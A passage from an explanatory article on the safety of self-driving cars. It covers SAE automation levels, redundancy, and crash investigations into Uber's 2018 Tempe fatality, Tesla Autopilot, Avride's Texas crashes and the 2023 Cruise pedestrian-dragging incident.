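# The safety of autonomous cars, drones and robots: what crashes, test miles and safety engineering can show

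## Background: autonomous systems and ordinary safety engineering

An autonomous vehicle or robot senses its surroundings, interprets them and chooses its own movements without a person steering it. The best-known examples are the driverless taxis that now carry passengers in several American cities. Delivery drones and mobile robots work on the same principle. In a car, the hardware and software that do all of the driving, within stated limits, are called an automated driving system (ADS).

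Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with no human driver on board, far more than any person drives in a lifetime. It counts 0.67 crashes per million miles in which someone reported an injury, regardless of fault, or roughly 180 crashes in total. The company says this rate is far below that of human drivers. A mile driven without a crash shows at least that the system handled the conditions in that mile. How much it shows about the next mile depends on how the system makes decisions and who was there to correct them.

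### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 miles per hour along a street of parked cars when a pedestrian steps out from between two of them, 20 metres ahead.

Most driverless cars carry several kinds of sensor, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains what each does. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras capture colour and writing, such as traffic lights and street signs. Radar measures speed and works in rain, fog or dust that a camera can't see through. When a pedestrian is partly hidden by a car, a camera may pick up her head above the bonnet while the lidar gets only a few reflections from the rest of her. If she is behind a tall van, all three may miss her.

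Perception software then turns the measurements into objects, such as a person, each with a position and a speed. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical sequence that follows. Prediction forecasts where each road user will be over the next several seconds, for example whether a pedestrian will pause at the edge of a parked car to look or keep walking. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car. Control converts the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

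All of this has to happen fast. Suppose the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road. If the brakes engage half a second after she appears, the car stops in about 14.5 metres, before reaching her. If they take a full second, the car needs just over 20 metres and reaches her as it comes to rest. If they take a second and a half, it hits her at about 20 miles per hour.

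A mistake early in the chain also affects the later stages. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that a typical detector passes on only a box and a label, and drops context that the later stages could have used. For example, a box marked "pedestrian" leaves out the ball that just rolled into the road. If the prediction stage then forecasts that the pedestrian will wait, the planner will drive on even if it works perfectly.

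For more than two decades engineers mostly built these stages as separate modules and wrote many of the rules by hand. A programmer decided what the software should record about a nearby vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, doubts that anyone could complete such a list. "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer," he said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Companies have therefore increasingly used neural networks for these stages. These are programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting a very large number of internal values until the output fits the training data. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the network usually learns first by imitating good human driving, then by practising on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated,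 with rewards for safe outcomes. In 2024 Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network that runs from camera images to the car's controls.

Waymo also relies on learned components but keeps more structure between them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses sensor data into objects, another that interprets unusual scenes, and a third that predicts other road users' behavior and proposes trajectories. Waymo says a separate AI-based layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Its head of onboard software told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that rivals' reliance on single "end-to-end" systems introduces risks, though he has a commercial reason to think so. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field,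 calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded. Some people also use it for systems whose separate components are trained jointly, as Waymo's are.

In a hand-written system, an engineer can find the line of code that sets how far into the road a pedestrian must be before the car brakes. A learned system also has such a threshold, but it is spread over the network's internal values, so engineers have to find it by experiment.

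### Who is driving

The engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system can drive anywhere a human could). Most of the industry uses this scale, but only a few of its distinctions matter for safety evidence.

At SAE Level 1, the car handles either steering or speed but not both. At Level 2 it handles both, while a human watches and remains responsible. SAE calls Level 1 driver assistance and Level 2 partial driving automation, but in everyday use people call Level 2 driver assistance. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, summarizes the rule for Level 2 as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The rule applies even to recent products that can handle nearly a whole city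 trip. Level 3 systems do all of the driving but may ask a person to take over. Level 4 systems, which include today's driverless taxis, must also cope by themselves when something goes wrong, although only under certain conditions.

Before removing the human driver, a company usually tests the car with a safety driver, who is meant to take over when the system makes a mistake. SAE assigns levels by what the manufacturer intends the system to do, so a company can correctly call a car designed for Level 4 a Level 4 car even while a safety driver is correcting its mistakes. SAE also states explicitly that a level does not indicate how well the system performs.

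A crash-free mile driven with driver assistance or a safety driver is evidence about the machine and the human together. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, describes how developers try to separate the two by analysing, after a takeover, what the car would have done without it. This is reasonable, but it can only estimate whether the car would have crashed. Only driverless miles show the results of the system's decisions without a human driver to correct them.

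Test miles show how safe a system is only under the conditions where the company chose to run it. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other circumstances in which a system is designed to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A million miles driven there would be weak evidence of how safe the vehicle would be in a city at night.

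When a Level 4 car leaves its ODD, or a part breaks, it has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car might pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane, which is still dangerous on a fast road. The manoeuvre also needs a trigger, and there is none if every part is working but the software has failed to register a pedestrian.

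### Hazard, risk and reliability

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In the example, the hazard is a car passing the gap between parked cars too fast to stop if someone steps out. Most days nobody does. The fleet could pass thousands of such gaps too fast without a crash, and its crash record would not include any of these hazards.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A car that slows from 25 to 15 miles per hour beside parked cars lowers both. In engineering, a system is safe when no unreasonable risk remains, so a safe system can still carry some risk. Measurement alone cannot determine which risks are unreasonable.

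Reliability differs from safety in that it describes how dependably a system performs as specified. A car that never starts is unreliable but hurts nobody. A detector can be perfectly reliable and still be dangerous if it always ignores pedestrians who are less than half visible, as it was built to do.

People often confuse reliability with safety when they talk about miles. Kalra and Paddock define reliability as the chance of driving a given mile without a failure, or R = 1 − F, where F is the failure rate per mile. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so if a failure means a death, their reliability was 99.9999989 percent per mile. Although that is close to 100 percent, 32,719 people died that year. This figure measures one part of safety because the failures it includes are deaths. A brake pump's reliability measures only how often the pump breaks, and whether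 anyone gets hurt depends on the rest of the car.

### How engineers make an airbag safe

Long before autonomous vehicles, the car industry had a method for making dangerous machinery acceptably safe. For an airbag, engineers first write requirements, such as that the bag must inflate within a set number of milliseconds in a collision above a certain severity, and must not inflate when a wheel hits a pothole. They then build the sensor, inflator and bag to those requirements and test each part against them.

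Kalra and Paddock use curtain airbags to show why laboratory testing works for components but not for whole autonomous vehicles. Testers measure an airbag's inflation time, fill capacity and other responses across a range of temperatures and impact configurations, and then crash cars in a laboratory. They can do this because the airbag is simple enough, and its working conditions well defined enough, to recreate there. Kalra and Paddock argue that autonomous vehicles need extensive testing on public roads because the vehicles are so complex and the conditions so varied and unpredictable.

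*Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) repeats an example about failure rates from the safety engineer Philip Koopman and colleagues. In the example, a million cars each run for one hour a day, and society accepts one catastrophic failure in the whole fleet every 1,000 days. The fleet runs a billion hours in that time, so the average time between catastrophic failures must be a billion hours. Confirming that directly would take several billion hours of testing, which nobody can do on real roads.

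For ordinary parts, engineers reach such numbers with redundancy and some arithmetic. Testing a hundred units for 1,000 hours each gives 100,000 hours, enough for a rough idea of whether a part fails about once in that time. If a system has two such parts, either of which can do the job alone, and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. Somebody also has to notice and repair the first failure for this protection to last. Automated cars use the same idea. SAE gives the examples of a backup power source and a spare computing module that can bring the car to a stop. ISO 26262, the industry's standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, provides a framework for this kind of work.

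The calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Two computers that run the same trained network on the same sensor data will miss the same half-hidden pedestrian. A spare computer therefore protects against a burnt-out chip but not against errors that both computers make. Using different kinds of sensor works better, because fog that obscures a camera's view may not block radar.

### Three assumptions that autonomy weakens

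Engineers who use the safety method applied to airbags assume that they can specify the correct behaviour and list the operating conditions, and that a human will handle any situation they did not cover.

It is hard to write a requirement for when a car should brake for pedestrians. "Brake for anyone in the road" is clear, but the car would brake too late for someone who steps out close to it. "Brake for anyone who might step into the road" would make the car stop at every bus stop and risk being hit from behind. The right rule lies somewhere between and depends on the pedestrian's pace, where she is looking and perhaps whether she is holding a phone. Tesla's head of AI gave this sort of difficulty as a reason for dropping hand-written modules, according to Understanding AI: "codifying human values was really difficult." Engineers who train a system on examples don't have to write the rule,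 but testers then have no written rule to test against.

*Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2017), a study of testing challenges, found that safety practice at the time did not cover machine learning at all. Companies have since built tools for it. Waymo uses a learned "Critic" to flag bad driving, so that the driving software is not "grading its own homework". But Waymo also says that the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all draw on the same underlying model. This again raises doubts about independence, because the Critic may miss bad driving if all three share a blind spot.

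Listing the conditions is no easier. An ODD sets limits ("this city, below this speed, no snow") but doesn't specify everything that may happen within them. If the pedestrian scene is described by just six features, such as light, rain, the width of the gap, her height, her speed and her clothing, and each can take ten values, there are already a million versions of one event on one street. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of how engineers verify machine learning, reports that a US Air Force research project ran into the same explosion of possible states. Nebot and Berrio Perez call the space of driving scenarios effectively unbounded, but they are optimistic because networks trained on very large fleets have responded sensibly to situations that nobody programmed. This is an advantage over hand-written rules, though they concede that a network can struggle where examples are sparse.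 Road testing rarely meets those cases either, and Waymo also writes that it is impossible to find every edge case on the road.

Engineers have always counted on the driver of an ordinary car to respond when something fails. If a brake circuit fails, for example, the driver can press harder, steer away or pull the parking brake. A safety driver has the same role when autonomous cars are tested, but is an imperfect safeguard, as the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, showed in 2018. A driverless car has no such backup. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* argues that Level 4 and 5 vehicles should be tested without a driver because they have to handle dangerous situations alone, and that this is also why such tests are dangerous on public roads. A test with a safety driver measures the car and driver together, but removing the driver exposes other road users to whatever errors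 remain.

Companies use remote assistants, who respond to a vehicle's requests for help or suggest a way around an obstacle but do not steer. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The assistant can help because the car has already detected the object and stopped. If a car does not detect a pedestrian, it will not request help.

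## Crashes with a human supervisor at the wheel

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to Uber's self-driving division, and the company's automated driving system was driving it while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash with a self-driving car.

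The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is based on the car's sensor logs, video of the road and of the safety driver, and phone records.

Uber's record up to that night would not have alarmed many people. Its test fleet had driven about two million miles by the end of 2017. The cars had made about 50,000 trips on the 11.2-mile loop where Herzberg died, or some 560,000 miles if each trip was a full loop. From September 2016 until the crash, Uber logged 37 other crashes and incidents with the ADS driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. An Uber car struck something in only two. One hit a bent bollard, and the other hit a parked car after the safety driver swerved away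 from oncoming traffic.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The road was dry, the streetlights were on and the speed limit was 45 mph. The car was in the right-hand lane and Herzberg was crossing from its left. This is what the ADS logged:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
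| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
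| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency registered, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds, gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Safety driver turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg about 107 metres away, which left plenty of time to stop, but the software predicted her path badly. It based its predictions on an object's earlier positions and a typical "goal" for its class, so it would normally expect something classified as a vehicle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. This happened repeatedly as Herzberg walked steadily across the road, so the software kept losing the record of her movement.

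When the system had no tracking history for the pedestrian, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the system predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or a bicycle would, so in both cases it failed to predict that she would move in front of the Volvo.

The software had no "crossing the road" goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could in principle still predict that someone would cross between junctions, but only from the person's measured speed and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber trained its safety drivers to look out for jaywalkers, so it knew that people jaywalk.

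A second and a half before impact, the car's software planned a path to the right of Herzberg, whom it had classified as a stationary object. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that path would no longer avoid her.

### Braking that waited for a person

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. This gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

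Uber had limited the ADS to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. After the pause, the car braked if it could avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The limit on how fast braking could build up also mattered, because at that rate the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, longer than the time left. Uber later removed the pause, raised the build-up limit to 20 and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. With those settings, by a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car would have hit Herzberg at 20 to 25 mph instead of 39.

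The Volvo also had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gave better evidence by restaging the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed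 a lot before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed braking priorities with Volvo and left Volvo's system on.

### The safety driver and the company

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue during the previous loop. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to Uber's tablet, but the tablet's log recorded no interaction at that point.

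The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Dashboard video suggests that even an attentive driver could not have stopped, because she appears only about two seconds before the collision, but the camera recorded the scene as much darker than it was. Tempe's police chief said soon after the crash that it would have been difficult to avoid in any mode of driving. When police returned at the same time of night, however, an officer driving the Volvo could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away.

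The board named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The investigators reasoned that a system under development is bound to make mistakes, so the danger depends on what other safeguards can prevent those mistakes from causing a crash. They found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limits, and that it had removed a safeguard by switching off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it.

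Uber had removed another safeguard a few months earlier. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed its safety drivers, but Uber rarely reviewed the video. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules and fired nine of them. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

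The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but the safety driver was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

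Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. When it resumed that December, it ran the cars on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two people and a camera that alerted the safety driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also replayed the crash in simulation with newer software, which began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. This is decent evidence that Uber had fixed the faults behind this crash, but much weaker evidence about faults nobody had found yet.

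### Why it is hard to watch a system that rarely fails

One employee's carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the Tempe crash. The NTSB's review of the research found that people who monitor automation are worse at catching its failures when those failures are rare, and the board found the same pattern in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Researchers call the resulting drop in attention "automation complacency". The safety driver in Tempe had completed the same loop 73 times with the automated driving system in control, covering roughly 800 miles on the same few streets.

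Watching the road is also not enough to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. Each driver supervised a car for about 30 minutes while it steered and kept its distance from the vehicle ahead almost faultlessly. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a large garbage bag that the automation would not avoid.

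The researchers had told some drivers about the system's limits, and some cars reminded their drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The reminders kept people looking ahead, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had seen it but expected the car to deal with it.

A single surprise on a test track differs from months of professional supervision. Trained safety drivers might do better than the drivers in the test, or they might do worse because they have much longer than half an hour to learn to trust the machine. Either way, a camera that checks where the driver is looking, such as the one Uber added, deals with only part of the problem.

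### Driver assistance: Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise

Tesla's Autopilot puts ordinary car owners in a similar position. It is driver assistance (Level 2), so its crashes don't count as crashes of an ADS or of Tesla's separate driverless taxis. This section includes them because the owners also have to supervise a machine that usually drives correctly, but they have no training and no employer checking on them.

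In May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, and its driver died. The car was travelling at 74 mph, and neither Autopilot nor the driver braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention and overreliance on automation. It also faulted Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system on a road Tesla had not intended it for. The car monitored his attention through the slight force of his hands on the wheel, which is a poor guide to where someone is looking. The NTSB then recommended that six carmakers find better ways to sense whether a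 driver is engaged, as it recounts in its Tempe report.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, later reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was thought to have been in use, and closed the review in April 2024. It set aside about half, mostly because there was too little data or the crash had another explanation, which left 467. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to, and 14 people died. Investigators found 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds, including 19 in which it had been visible for 10 seconds or more.

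Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings through a software update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was adequate, partly because crashes had continued.

Tesla has generally answered that drivers agree to stay attentive and are responsible if they don't. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami accepted only part of that argument. The case concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. The jury assigned him two thirds of the responsibility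 and Tesla one third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jurors were deciding who should pay for one crash, so their verdict is weak evidence about how Autopilot performs in general. It does suggest that a company whose product makes watching difficult may still be liable when the driver was supposed to be watching.

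Other companies' systems have had similar crashes. The NTSB investigated two involving Ford's BlueCruise, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which three people in other vehicles died. In both cases, the data contained no braking or steering by the driver or the system just before impact. Investigators identified alcohol as one of the safety issues, so inattention alone does not explain these crashes.

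### Sixteen crashes in Texas

Eight years after the Tempe crash, some autonomous cars still run with one paid safety driver. Avride, which grew out of the Russian internet firm Yandex, has offered public rides in Dallas through Uber's app since December 2025, using Hyundai electric cars with a safety driver. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of Avride cars in Dallas and Austin, described in its *ODI Resume* (2026). In every crash, the ADS was driving and a safety driver was in the seat. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

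NHTSA investigators watched video of every crash and saw cars change lanes into vehicles beside them, fail to slow for stopped or slow-moving traffic ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The investigators wrote that this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". According to Jones, in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, only one crash report mentioned a safety driver trying to intervene, though others may have tried without anyone recording it.

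Avride replied, in a statement published in The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm is Being Investigated For Crashes With Safety Drivers*, that most of the cars had been moving slowly and that other road users had set off many of the incidents. It said it had made changes in response to each incident and that the number of incidents per mile driven had steadily fallen. It gave no mileage, so nobody outside the company can check whether the rate fell.

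In August 2026 Avride recalled the software on all 223 of its affected vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), states that the automated driving system could veer or merge into the next lane without leaving a safe distance from a vehicle already there. Avride attributed this to the system carrying out inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence", and said such a move could leave the safety driver with "inadequate time to intervene effectively".

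Supervision failed differently here than in Tempe, where someone watching the road would have had seconds to act. When a car swerves into a vehicle beside it, even an alert safety driver may have almost no time to react. A signal before the move doesn't necessarily help, because the safety driver has to work out whether the car is about to make an ordinary lane change or a bad one.

The explanation covers only some of the crashes. When an Avride car failed to slow for stopped traffic or drove into a stationary object, a watchful person might have had longer to react. NHTSA has not published the videos, and Avride declined to tell The Autopian whether the safety drivers could have prevented the crashes.

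Avride had finished installing the main software fixes on 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened, and filed the recall months later to meet its legal duty to notify the regulator. The new part of the recall was a collision warning for the safety driver, which had reached 60 percent of the fleet by 8 August. The warning can help if the software detects the conflict early enough, but it may come too late, or not at all, if the software misjudges the gap beside the car with high confidence.

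### From one crash to a crash rate

Crash investigations are very good at showing how a crash happened. The logs from Tempe showed that the car's sensors had tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds, but the software kept discarding her path, a fault that better sensors alone would not have fixed. Without the logs, it would have been reasonable to guess that the sensors had missed her because she was wearing dark clothes at night. Investigators could also test what might have changed the outcome by driving the road again, restaging the crash and checking the safety driver's account against the tablet's log.

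Herzberg's death does not show how often such a crash would happen. The software fault was presumably there on many earlier trips around the loop, but it killed nobody until she crossed at a particular point while the safety driver was looking at her phone. If she had crossed a minute later, Uber's car would have had the same fault but no deaths on its record. Even a known crash rate would have measured the car and its safety driver together, rather than the car alone.

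Collecting more crash reports does not solve this unless someone also counts the miles driven. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted 1,493 crashes reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system (ADS) had been engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Among cars and other light vehicles, those with no safety driver accounted for 5 percent of the crashes in 2021 and 89 percent in the first half of 2025. Espeland links the growing number of driverless crashes to the growing number of miles, and makes no safety claims from the counts.

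In the same data, when a safety driver was aboard and the ADS was still driving, the test car hit the other vehicle in only 1 of 30 sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. When the safety driver had deliberately taken over just beforehand, it did so in 8 of 24. People may steer badly in a hurry, or they may take over mainly when a collision is already likely. The table lists only crashes, so it leaves out any takeovers that prevented one.

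Some crashes are counted late or not at all. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when NTSB investigators called. Ford's cars sent data back to the company, but Ford had not designed that system to report crashes. So in a crash rate for privately owned cars with driver assistance, both the number of crashes and the number of miles people drove with the system on can be uncertain.

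## Crashes with no driver on board

Removing the safety driver means that person's inattention can no longer contribute to a crash, but it also leaves no one in the driver's seat to notice when a crash happens. Unless remote staff connect in time to help, the software has to determine what the car hit and whether the car should move.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, opened a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in September 2021. By its own count, its cars drove more than five million miles before one first injured a pedestrian, on 2 October 2023. Cruise called this total driving, so it may include miles with a safety driver.

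Cruise paid for two reports on the crash and later published them (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed what the car did. Neither firm reviewed Cruise's safety practices as a whole, and the public copy of Exponent's report has many blacked-out passages. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both reports and judged the car more harshly than Exponent had.

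At about 9:29 p.m. a Cruise taxi with nobody inside was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets, next to a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars moved off. A woman then stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds and threw her in front of the taxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

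The times below are in seconds from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Time | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Taxi's software orders braking and steering |
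| 0 | 18.6 | Taxi hits her |
| 0.23 | | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Taxi stops |
| 1.83 to 8.8 | up to 7.7 | Taxi drags her about 20 feet |

Uber's software in Tempe never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, but Cruise's software classified this woman correctly 38 seconds before the impact and tracked her until after the Nissan hit her. Its weakness was in prediction. Almost 5 seconds before the taxi hit her, the paths the software had predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either would get in the taxi's way, but not whether they might hit each other.

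The taxi also sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time it arrived. But Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that speeding up leaves less time to deal with a surprise.

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have stopped in time if it had begun braking the moment she landed in its lane, but it began about half a second later. Exponent also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That seems inconsistent with its own figures. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, when the Nissan hit her the taxi was about 75 feet from the point where it later struck her, and it could stop in 21.5 feet. To brake at that point, the software would have had to treat a crash in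 the next lane as a reason to brake.

A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake, a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The driver would have had 2.9 seconds. This assumes the driver would start reacting only when the Nissan hit her. A driver who had already slowed down on seeing her stranded in traffic would have had a better chance of avoiding her.

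### Why the taxi drove on

The taxi stopped with the woman underneath it and set off again a twentieth of a second later. Exponent traced this to two errors.

The response of Cruise's software to a collision depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. In this case a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side impact the software chose to pull over and stop. It located the impact using the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

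Even then the taxi should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

A camera on the taxi's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time the car was dragging her. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because her body was resisting its movement, which made one rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software responded as it would to a malfunction. Otherwise, the taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

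Exponent found no broken part or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. But it added that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

The taxi pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, and that it is worth waiting briefly for remote staff. He also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. The case for a safety driver is stronger here than in many of the crashes with one on board, because the dragging lasted 7 seconds and anyone in the driver's seat would have felt the wheel go over something.

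A car that waits where it stopped can block an ambulance or cause another crash. Cruise's cars drew complaints for getting stranded in San Francisco almost from the start of service, according to Smart Cities Dive. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. Many of Waymo's cars also blocked streets in the city during a power cut in December 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A rule that keeps a car still after it has hit something that might be a person should block far fewer streets than a rule for every kind of trouble, because it would apply far less often.

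Cruise's mileage was almost no help in judging whether its cars would stay put or pull over with an injured person underneath. If no Cruise car had injured a pedestrian before, none had been in that situation. The company could have looked for the fault in simulation or by analysing the design, but not in its road record.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineering director posted on the company's internal chat that the taxi had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees had received this information before the company briefed officials later that day.

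According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise staff played or tried to play a 45-second video of the dragging for the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state. Internet problems probably kept the officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The city's transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly that afternoon and asked about it. Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the dragging.

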